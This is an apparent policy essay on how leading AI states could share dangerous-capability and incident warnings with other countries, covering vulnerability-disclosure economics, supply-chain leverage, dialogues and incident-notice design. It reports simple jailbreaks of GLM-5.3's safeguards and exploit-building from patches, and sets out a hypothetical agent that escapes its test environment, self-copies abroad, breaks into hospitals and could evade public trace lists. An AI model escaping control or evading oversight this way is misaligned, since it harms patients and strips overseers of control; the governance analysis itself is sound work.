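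If nobody warns the hospitals, they start work when the attacks start. On average half of them are unprotected over the next 12 months, and the damage comes to $600 million. With six months' warning, half are already safe when the open model arrives and the rest finish over the following six months, so the damage falls to $150 million. The general formula is:

Damage = h × (R − w)² / 2R

Here h is the monthly damage when nobody is protected, R is the number of months repairs take, and w is the number of months of warning, up to R. The earliest months of warning help most, since three months would save about $260 million of the $450 million. Repair time matters even more.

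| Time needed for repairs | Damage without warning | Damage with six months' warning | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $150 million | None | $150 million |
| 12 months | $600 million | $150 million | $450 million |
| 5 years | $3 billion | $2.43 billion | $570 million |

If repairs take three months, the government can keep the secret for three months and still warn everyone in time. If they take five years, as they might for a widely used encryption method, a six-month warning saves the most money but prevents less than a fifth of the damage.

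The value of hiding the capability depends on how much a warning would shorten the American lead. A warning that doesn't reveal the method might still show a rival that the attack is possible and lead it to build its own version a month sooner. The United States would then lose one month of exclusive use, and silence would be better overall only if that month were worth more than $450 million. If the warning revealed the method, attackers could use it immediately and the hospitals would gain no time.

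No government would count the full $450 million as its own gain. If a fifth of the damage would occur in the United States, the US government could save $90 million by privately warning American hospitals. Warning foreign hospitals would save the other $360 million, but the US would have a selfish reason to do so only if their countries could offer something in return or if attacks on those hospitals would also hurt Americans. A leading state may therefore keep even short-lived secrets from countries with nothing to trade.

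Defenders got a head start in 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations with access to Mythos Preview from April found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before a comparable open-weight model existed. Zhipu released that model, GLM-5.3, in August. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in stressing the danger, but the British institute also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

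People still have to repair software flaws after finding them. In October, so many critical flaws became public that people called the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report that emergency responders were strained. Lambert thought this looked like the system working, since more people were repairing software.

Security fixes can also reveal the flaws they repair. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Governments therefore have good reason to share technical details with only a few people until users have the fix.

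That reason doesn't apply to a general warning that models can now do such things. The Five Eyes security agencies issued one in June, publicly telling organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can limit these abilities to well-meaning users.

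### Secrets that last for years

A weakness in a state's own systems can stay secret much longer than a model's test score. Power stations and military networks often run old software because replacing it is slow and expensive. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that when Zhipu tried GLM-5.3 on 269 software projects, it found 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old. AI may now expose such weaknesses sooner, at least where an attacker can examine the code.

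The defences around a laboratory's model weights also stay sensitive for a long time, since a company can't rebuild its data centres every few months. The list of weapons that depend on a particular model does too. A trick for getting round a closed model's safeguards should lose its value once the developer blocks it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a trick that works on one copy will always work on that copy.

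Other countries rarely need the secrets that stay valuable longest, so a broad forum would have little reason to request them. Kenya, for example, has no use for a list of weaknesses in American power stations unless it runs the same equipment. It does need to know what kinds of attack AI models can now carry out, but keeping that sort of information secret gives only a brief advantage, because it soon becomes public through open-weight models.

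### Who has the computing power

Non-leading states need something to offer in exchange for information, and they are weakest in computing power. The UN scientific panel's figures, also reported by UN News (2026), give the United States 75% of computing power and China 15%, leaving only about 10% for all other countries.

The panel's figures are probably somewhat old. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the United States the same share in a dataset of 500 machines that ends in 2025, so the panel may have drawn on it. Companies have installed a lot of new equipment since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a more recent count that tracks chips instead of machines. It shows that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, almost twice the panel's figure.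 The two counts cover different things, so the difference doesn't mean that other countries are catching up.

A government may also learn little from hosting a data centre. American companies own many of the data centres in other countries, and the operator, rather than the host government, keeps the records of what each model did.

Companies outside the United States and China also train models. South Korea produced eight of the models that Epoch AI listed as notable in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). But funding is very unequal. Five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, while the EU offered up to €10 billion of public money for its planned AI "gigafactories".

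### What other countries can offer or withhold

The American and Chinese AI industries both rely on foreign suppliers, and some countries have customers, skills or evidence that the leading states want.

| Asset | Main holders outside the leading states | Value to a leading state | Difficulty in bargaining with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | The Netherlands | Factories need them to print advanced chips | American export rules cover some foreign equipment that uses American technology |
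| Chip manufacture | Taiwan | Its factories make most of the advanced chips that American companies design | Taiwan depends on American military support |
| Memory | South Korea | AI processors need its high-bandwidth memory | Korean companies would lose their largest customers |
| Wafers, optics and materials | Japan and Germany, among others | Chip factories can't run without them | Buyers can develop other suppliers |
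| Data centre sites | Countries with spare land and electricity | Room to expand | Companies can build elsewhere |
| Talent | Britain, Canada and India, among others | Researchers and engineers | People can emigrate, and governments don't control them |
| Markets | The EU and other large economies | Sales | Companies can delay or withhold products |
| Testing institutes | Britain and Japan, among others | Independent evidence about dangerous abilities | Testing a closed model takes the developer's permission |
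| First sight of harm | Any country that an AI agent attacks | Records of how the agent behaved | The victim has to notice and understand the attack |

Perhaps a dozen non-leading states therefore have something significant to give, but most of the rest have much less. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN summary of the panel's report, says that many developing countries depend on technology they can't build, inspect or audit.

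Testing is the asset that relates most directly to safety. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3, which found the model more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026). Japan didn't need permission to test the model because Zhipu had published the weights. By testing open models, a non-leading state can learn roughly what the best closed models could do half a year earlier. CAISI, the American testing centre, had also evaluated GLM-5.2, so Japanese tests of Chinese models may confirm American results more often than they add to them.

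A country that suffers an attack may have evidence that no laboratory has. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that by mid-August suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. The report doesn't name the country, and Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, sells protection against such attacks. If the report is right, American defenders could learn from that government's computer logs how the system moved through a real network. Sweden was in a similar position in 1986, when its radiation alarms revealed facts about Chernobyl that Moscow had not announced.

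But a state can't plan to be the victim of an attack, and its evidence is useful only once the harm has begun. It might also prefer to hide the attack, for the same reasons that leading states hide their weaknesses.

### Dependence or bargaining power

Analysts disagree about whether these assets give middle powers influence. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Wedding Photo in Beijing*, Muhammad Amir argues that Australia can write safety principles and host dialogues, but that this work matters only where the rules are still undecided. Washington and Beijing use licences and trade restrictions to decide who may buy advanced chips. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, but the companies held back after guidance from Beijing. No third country had a say in either decision, though both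 affected the supply of chips everywhere.

AI Frontiers argues that middle powers have "(some) agency", but that their access to chips and models depends on the policies of the two leading states. It predicts that if those states restrict access to their best models, other countries will get it only if they are both hard to replace and able to prevent leaks. Britain's 1958 nuclear bargain fits that pattern, but Mexico or Indonesia would find both conditions hard to meet.

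Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, is more hopeful. She argues that influence comes from holding a specific part of the supply chain, and that small groups of countries with complementary parts could bargain together without any member being able to easily coerce the others. For example, companies in France, Israel, the United States and Sweden supply the substrates, wafers and lasers for the optical technology used with advanced AI chips.

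Her own example of leverage also shows a drawback. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. This kind of threat may work only once. It is also out of proportion to the request. If the Netherlands withheld lithography machines to get accident reports, it would hurt its most valuable technology company and many chipmakers.

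Brookings also wants middle powers to work together, but it advises them not to use their supply-chain positions as leverage. It says even a friendly coalition could provoke Washington, which might attach conditions to chip licences or cloud contracts, impose tariffs, or use security ties to discourage members. A draft State Department letter from the summer of 2026 suggests how this might begin. It would tell recipients that they couldn't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters, which revealed the draft, could not establish whether the department would send it.

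Brookings prefers to use purchasing power, and proposes that European, Japanese and South Korean governments commit part of their public spending to one another's AI suppliers. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. Most of that has nothing to do with AI, but a government can write conditions into its AI contracts without threatening anyone's chip supply. For example, a contract could require the supplier to report serious incidents involving the model promptly.

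The argument that middle powers have bargaining power is stronger when they want information than when they want chips or access to models. A leading state loses little by sharing a bare incident warning, so middle powers would need only modest leverage to obtain one. If they want details that would help an attacker, there is a stronger case that they depend on the leading state, because it would be risking much more than a sale.

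No coalition of non-leading states appears to have used its supply chains to obtain information about dangerous AI capabilities or incidents. The EU has come closest. Its 27 members used access to their common market to require incident reports, but those reports came from OpenAI, not the US government. Amir proposes a coalition of Australia, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Singapore, and notes that no such coalition exists.

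Part of the reason is that the likely members disagree. France at first opposed the EU joining Pax Silica, and Japan and South Korea distrust each other over technology transfers. Private companies also own most of the important assets and would lose sales in a dispute. Information also hasn't been a priority. Amir wants joint purchasing of computing power or a common position on chip exports, Liu wants more resilient supply chains, and Brookings wants capacity and choice. None of them proposes that middle powers use their leverage to demand warnings.

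## What can be shared safely, and which forums could carry it

Other countries can't usefully demand warnings about AI until someone works out which facts a leading state could share with little harm to itself. Researchers have worked on this since at least 2024, mostly with American-Chinese talks in mind. Their lists of such facts also help in judging proposals for new forums, because a forum achieves little if its members aren't willing to share anything in it.

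### Topics that give little away

Guest and Williams sorted topics for unofficial American-Chinese dialogues by their risk of proliferation and of unintended capability disclosure. Their test is whether people can discuss a topic without drawing on unpublished technical details or unpublished facts about what a country's AI can do. Many topics pass this test, including how to run outside audits of models, whether a country needs one AI regulator or several, and which lines no developer should cross.

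Technical safety research is harder to sort into what is and isn't safe to share, because a method that makes a model safer may also make it more useful. Guest and Williams pick out three fields where they think this is less likely. Multi-agent safety studies what happens when AI systems interact. Power aversion aims to stop a system from gathering money or influence for itself. Anomaly detection looks for signs that a system is behaving abnormally.

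Guest and Williams also separate tests for offensive abilities, such as designing a bioweapon, from tests for evasive ones, such as copying itself to a server the model's developer doesn't control. Testers often have to work to draw out a model's full ability, so anyone who learns how a good bioweapon test works also learns part of how to get those skills out of a model. A rival would find it harder to turn a model's ability to evade all human control into a weapon. Guest and Williams would therefore start by sharing methods of testing for evasion.

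People can reveal facts without stating them. If an expert mentions that a developer has begun testing for a particular danger, listeners may conclude that the developer's models are close to posing it. A delegation that talks mostly about cyberattacks may lead others to think that its country's laboratories have seen something worrying.

Guest and Williams acknowledge that discussions would often be more productive if participants could describe what they had seen in unreleased models, but their approach rules this out. In a forum that kept strictly to safe topics, officials from Kenya or Brazil would learn little that they couldn't already have read. The forum could still help them interpret the research, and it would let each government see which dangers the others take seriously.

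### Joint work between rivals

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, assesses four areas of technical work against four risks.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research: ways to check claims about an AI system or data centre | Unlikely when it only confirms a claim | Avoidable by checking facts that both sides know | Possible, because the work may reveal details of chips or site security | A rival could build in a hidden flaw and fake compliance |
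| Protocols: written procedures and standards | Very unlikely | Minimal where both sides know the subject | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive subjects | Little, though states may bend standards in their own favour |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Possible, though perhaps by little | Less likely, since both sides can use it | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of the computers, or tampering |
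| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Unlikely, except by giving developers a target | Possible, through techniques that draw out a model's full ability | Likely for hacking, unlikely for bias | Possible in joint tests that give access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and protocols the easiest areas for rivals to cooperate on. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know. Verification confirms one side's claim, and the two sides can agree beforehand on how much the checker will see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The host country could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own.

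The case for protocols is stronger than for verification. Engineers may need detailed knowledge of a chip to design a device that monitors it, and inspecting a data centre raises the same trade-off between transparency and security. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find hidden flaws. This would help against sabotage, but it wouldn't stop inspectors from remembering sensitive details. Their ranking is a reasoned judgement rather than a measurement, and it doesn't weigh the benefits of each area, so the safest work could be the least useful.

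What a state can safely share also changes over time. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The locks were then simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. The United States did not give China the same help in the 1990s.

Bucknall and colleagues propose a protocol with a common definition of an AI incident and agreed rules on which facts go to whom. This kind of protocol matters especially to countries outside the two leading states. Any government can help write it, because doing so requires no secret information.

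### Whether two states are enough

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a track II dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by members of both delegations on how criminals and terrorists might misuse AI. The essays give individual views, not a joint finding, but all four authors agree that the two countries should cooperate.

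Kyle Chan, from the American side, proposes that the two countries agree on limits for what models will help with, so that criminals can't turn to the laxer country's models. Chan also proposes that they set up emergency hotlines and share information about people who have tried to misuse models. Sharing that information would be risky because Chan would include examples of what these people asked and how the models answered, and examples of successful misuse would show a rival where the safeguards are weak.

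Zheng Lefeng, from the Chinese side, calls cooperation between the United States and China necessary but "far from sufficient". AI is cheap, easy to copy and already in commercial use everywhere, so malicious users can move to whichever systems have the weakest rules. Zheng proposes that Washington and Beijing agree on red lines first and then take them to regional forums and the UN. Michael O'Hanlon, an American member, doubts that even good bilateral measures will work unless the major powers act with shared purpose, partly because laboratories and computers are much harder to monitor than missile sites.

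Zheng's argument is about rules, which have to apply widely to work. It doesn't follow that every country needs the secret intelligence behind them.

### How well experts predict governments

Experts correctly identified communication about AI incidents as something the U.S. and Chinese governments could agree on. In an essay written before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called for better communication about major AI incidents. Soon after the visit, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, outlined how a channel could work. The governments agreed to create one in September. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the experts influenced that decision or only anticipated it.

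Rankings of risk have been a poorer guide to which topics the two governments pursue. Bucknall and colleagues consider cooperation on methods of testing models harder for rivals than joint research on verification. Yet Bessent expects the two countries to compare testing methods, and neither government has announced joint research on verification.

Cooperation between researchers is a poor guide to whether their governments will cooperate. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, but the two governments held their first official talks on AI only in 2024. People who join track II dialogues also tend to believe in dialogue, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a defence ministry would accept. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, called the results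 of the official talks modest and pointed to disagreements over the UN's role.

Organisation may matter as much as trust. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow up, "leader-level endorsement produces a channel rather than a process". In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts, citing the Geneva meeting of 2024, which stalled. They would also keep chip controls and policy on open models off the agenda. Those exclusions are political judgements about what would wreck a meeting, and can't be worked out from a list of technically safe topics.

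### Sorting the facts in one warning

Suppose an AI agent in an American laboratory leaves its test environment, copies itself to rented servers abroad and enters hospital networks through an unpatched flaw in remote-access software. If the United States decides to send a notice, it could divide the facts as follows.

| Field | All states | Affected states | The other leading state |
|---|---|---|---|
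| Time | When the escape began, and whether it is over | When the agent entered each of their networks | The same as all states |
| Kind of harm | Loss of control and break-ins at hospitals, with no known injuries | Which of their services are at risk | The same as all states, plus an assurance that no government sent the agent |
| Affected systems | Hospital networks with remote access | Names and addresses of the affected networks on their own territory | Any servers on its territory that the agent is using |
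| Defensive steps | Restrict remote access and check for unfamiliar accounts | Detailed traces to look for, and help with removing the agent | A request to isolate those servers and not to retaliate |
| Model capability | The agent can work unsupervised and break into ordinary networks | Whether it can copy itself again or resist removal | The same as all states, with no test scores |
| Method | Nothing until users have the repair | A temporary fix, without the details of the flaw | Nothing until users have the repair |

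The sender should assume that anything in the first column will become public, because 192 other governments will read it. Each affected state gets details only of its own networks, so Brazil doesn't learn which Japanese hospitals are vulnerable. China gets fewer technical details than an affected state, unless the agent has reached its hospitals too. It still gets the assurance about intent, because it might otherwise retaliate. The full method goes first to the company that makes the software, since only that company can fix it for everyone. Once most users have installed the fix, the method can move to the first column.

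This division keeps the most dangerous facts among very few people and still gives every country something it can act on. It works less well when the sender doesn't know where the agent has gone. Every country would then need a list of traces to check for, but an agent with internet access could read a public list and change its behaviour. As a compromise, the sender could publish the traces the agent has already left, because those would remain in old records, and give the rest to national response teams.

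Governments would also have to agree on when to send a notice. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that most official definitions of an incident require actual harm. California's law on frontier AI covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. The example would not meet that condition, although a warning would be most useful before anyone was hurt.

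*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test with eight criteria to deal with this problem. Under this test, loss of the developer's control is enough to call for international coordination, even if no one has been harmed. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even one case of smallpox. In a trial on ten incidents, the test sent five for international coordination, marked two for an alert and discarded three. One of the two alerts concerned an autonomous agent that had pursued its own strategy, so the test would not send every worrying agent to the highest level. The test also discarded a case of military targeting because it follows the exclusions in existing rules, so a notice system built on it would exclude military uses, as the UN dialogue does.

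The weakness of tiered notices is that the sender decides which facts to restrict. A government could restrict an embarrassing fact by calling it dangerous. A standard form would help a little, because the sender would have to mark each field it withheld and recipients would know what was missing. Victims should also be able to start a notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

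Elmgren and Koh propose a three-tier system for the US-China channel. It would be voluntary and run by civilian agencies. Officials would use it routinely so that it still worked in a crisis, whereas calls on an existing military telephone link require 48 hours' notice. Elmgren and Koh would start with two countries to keep coordination simple, but let others join later. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, add a standing dialogue in which the two countries would agree on definitions and review past incidents.

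Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and exclude attribution, meaning claims about who was behind an incident. Chan, however, wants a hotline so that the two countries can establish who launched an attack before either responds. In the example, the assurance that no government sent the agent is the statement most likely to prevent retaliation, but a strictly technical channel might have to leave it out.

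### A summit with an inner group

Velasco and colleagues propose a two-track summit in which a country's strength in the technology and its existing or planned AI regulation would both count towards a place in the core group on advanced AI. They suggest 16 possible members for that group: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Leading AI companies could attend as observers.

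This core group would protect fewer secrets than its size suggests, because both leading states belong to it. If each of a member's 15 partners had a 2% chance of leaking a fact, the chance of a leak would be about 26%, not counting the companies. Members could compare safety thresholds or check whether companies had kept their promises, but they couldn't safely discuss an unrepaired flaw. Velasco and colleagues defend the small group mainly as a way to stay focused and reach agreements, an argument that doesn't depend on secrecy.

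Thirteen non-leading states and the EU would clearly gain from the design, since they would meet the United States and China together and help set the agenda. Other countries would gain much less. The proposed core has no African or Latin American member, and the wider group would discuss opportunities while the core dealt with dangers. Hosting would rotate between regions, but only core members could bid, so no African or Latin American country could host under the proposed membership.

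In July 2026 Velasco and colleagues renewed the proposal. They welcomed the wider participation in Paris and Delhi but argued that the series still relied on informal structures and each host's agenda. They want public engagement to grow without displacing sustained work on frontier AI. The next summit will be in Geneva in 2027, according to Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*. Switzerland isn't on the list of 16 either, so governments have not been choosing hosts by the proposed rule.

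### A summit tied to the testing institutes

Lucia Velasco, the Oxford proposal's first author, made a related case in *The AI Summit Series*, an article she wrote alone before the Paris summit. GovAI, a research organisation, published it as her own view. Velasco argued that the series needed a clear purpose to compete with all the other meetings on AI. She would focus it on advanced AI, give companies and civil society a real role, and tie the agenda to the work of the AI safety institutes. The summit could help the institutes agree on research, data sharing and common tests, and perhaps on a joint response to new dangers.

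Under this design, specialists could compare sensitive results and give ministers only the conclusions. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* similarly predicts that some evaluations will stay classified while scientists standardise others for open international use. Countries with testing teams would learn by working with other countries' teams, while those without could run the published tests on open-weight models.

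China's absence from the institutes' network is the main difficulty. The Oxford proposal warns that a summit relying heavily on the network could make China feel excluded. China has a possible partner for the network, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a counterpart to the safety institutes. But if the association joined, American and British testers would probably share less about hacking and biology. The summit would then have to choose between including both leading states and discussing the most sensitive tests.

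### A technical body that holds secrets

A technical body could receive the whole notice and send each government its part, so the sender would no longer decide alone who learned what. At a panel in Delhi in February 2026, Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, asked whether an international incident response centre should be a priority. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, considered transparency and incident reporting the most important safety infrastructure to build now. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the OECD's reporting framework could develop into such a centre.

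Carnegie and Carson's work on nuclear intelligence suggests that a body with secure storage and strict rules could persuade states to share more. Its staff could check a notice of an accident against evidence from victims. States that don't lead in AI would then get the warning from a source with less reason to play down the accident. Some technical tools could reduce how much information the body needs to see. Bucknall and colleagues mention test environments that keep the test data private, and call for methods that would let outsiders check how well model weights are protected without accessing them.

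However, a body that holds the secrets of both leading states would be an obvious target for their intelligence services. It could refuse to store methods and capability details, which would make it less attractive to spies but less able to check what a government tells it.

Membership is also a problem, because China doesn't belong to the OECD. A centre there might start without one of the two states whose participation matters most. A UN body could include both states, but the existing UN panel and dialogue have no procedures for confidential material.

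### Middle powers as go-betweens

A middle power on good terms with both leading states could host their talks, carry messages between them or pass warnings to countries that neither would contact directly. Camp and Bachman suggest that the United States work with Britain and Japan if cooperation with China proves impossible. Britain also has direct contact with China on AI. According to Elmgren and Koh, the Chinese foreign ministry's AI coordinator co-chaired a dialogue with Britain.

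Singapore may be better placed to pass on warnings. It has published an agreed set of priorities for AI safety research and is preparing a second edition. Its neighbours belong to an AI safety network that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations set up under Malaysia's chairmanship in 2025. A leading state could give Singapore a warning, and Singapore could remove the sensitive details and send the rest through that network. The leading state would then have to trust only one careful government with those details, and Southeast Asian countries would get warnings they might otherwise miss.

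The go-between would depend on the sender's goodwill, though, as Britain's testers depended on Anthropic's. It could lose its access if it passed on too much, which would give it a reason to withhold information. It would also add a step when hours matter, so a working direct channel between the two leading states would be faster.

### The countries left outside

All these designs let some governments know more than others. Many of the countries that would know least have weak defences, and they may reject rules they had no part in writing. The non-nuclear states made a similar complaint about the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty and won changes to it. Qi Haotian, another member of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, points out that many developing countries are more exposed to AI-assisted crime and disinformation and less able to respond. He wants American-Chinese cooperation to build their capacity,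 "not technological exclusion".

Excluding other countries could also make the rules less effective. If criminals choose the least regulated systems, as Zheng expects, a country that ignores an agreement between the United States and China can undo much of its effect. An excluded government also has little reason to search its data centres for someone else's escaped AI agent, especially if nobody told it about the agreement before it became public.

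In June 2026, Washington gave such governments another reason for distrust when it cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* argues that Washington would then struggle to persuade other countries to stop relying on Chinese models. A government that wants to keep both suppliers may resist rules that seem likely to favour one of them.

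Even a topic that experts consider fairly safe can cause resentment. Guest and Williams recommend that Americans and Chinese discuss how to stop dangerous AI from spreading to third countries while still sharing AI's benefits. They consider this fairly safe because it doesn't require unpublished information. But third countries have an obvious interest in talks about which AI they may have. Sun Chenghao, writing with Xiao's group, denies that cooperation is meant to create a "G2" that runs AI for everyone, but a denial from one of the two countries is unlikely to settle the matter.

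Defenders of small groups can reply that broad forums can do plenty without secrets, such as agreeing on norms, helping countries defend themselves and publishing science. Sun suggests that the United States and China ask other nuclear powers to accept their principle of human control over nuclear weapons, and then take it to the UN. Accepting the principle would reveal nothing about a country's arsenal. The proposal may still fail at the UN, since the United States voted against a resolution on a similar subject there in 2025.

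The case for defensive help is stronger, because a hospital with trained staff and up-to-date software is safer whether or not its government knows how an American model works. At the Delhi panel, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank described exercises in which large technology companies stage attacks so that countries with few specialists can learn to defend against them. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that small states can't dictate rules for systems built elsewhere but can turn scientific knowledge into policy. She compared this to aviation, where authorities set safe distances between aircraft after long testing. Her Malaysian counterpart, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them.

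Publishing science also helps, within limits. The OECD keeps a public catalogue of tools for testing AI, and the UN's scientific panel can explain published results to countries without their own experts. But a hospital can't learn from published research that an AI agent entered its network last night. Without some information from inside the leading states, excluded countries would also find it hard to check whether those states were following a norm.

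Broad forums could fill part of that gap by distributing the column of an incident notice meant for all states. The facts in it would already be safe to publish, so sharing them with 192 governments would add little risk. The UN dialogue could do this for civilian accidents without a new treaty, though someone would have to maintain a contact list between its yearly meetings.
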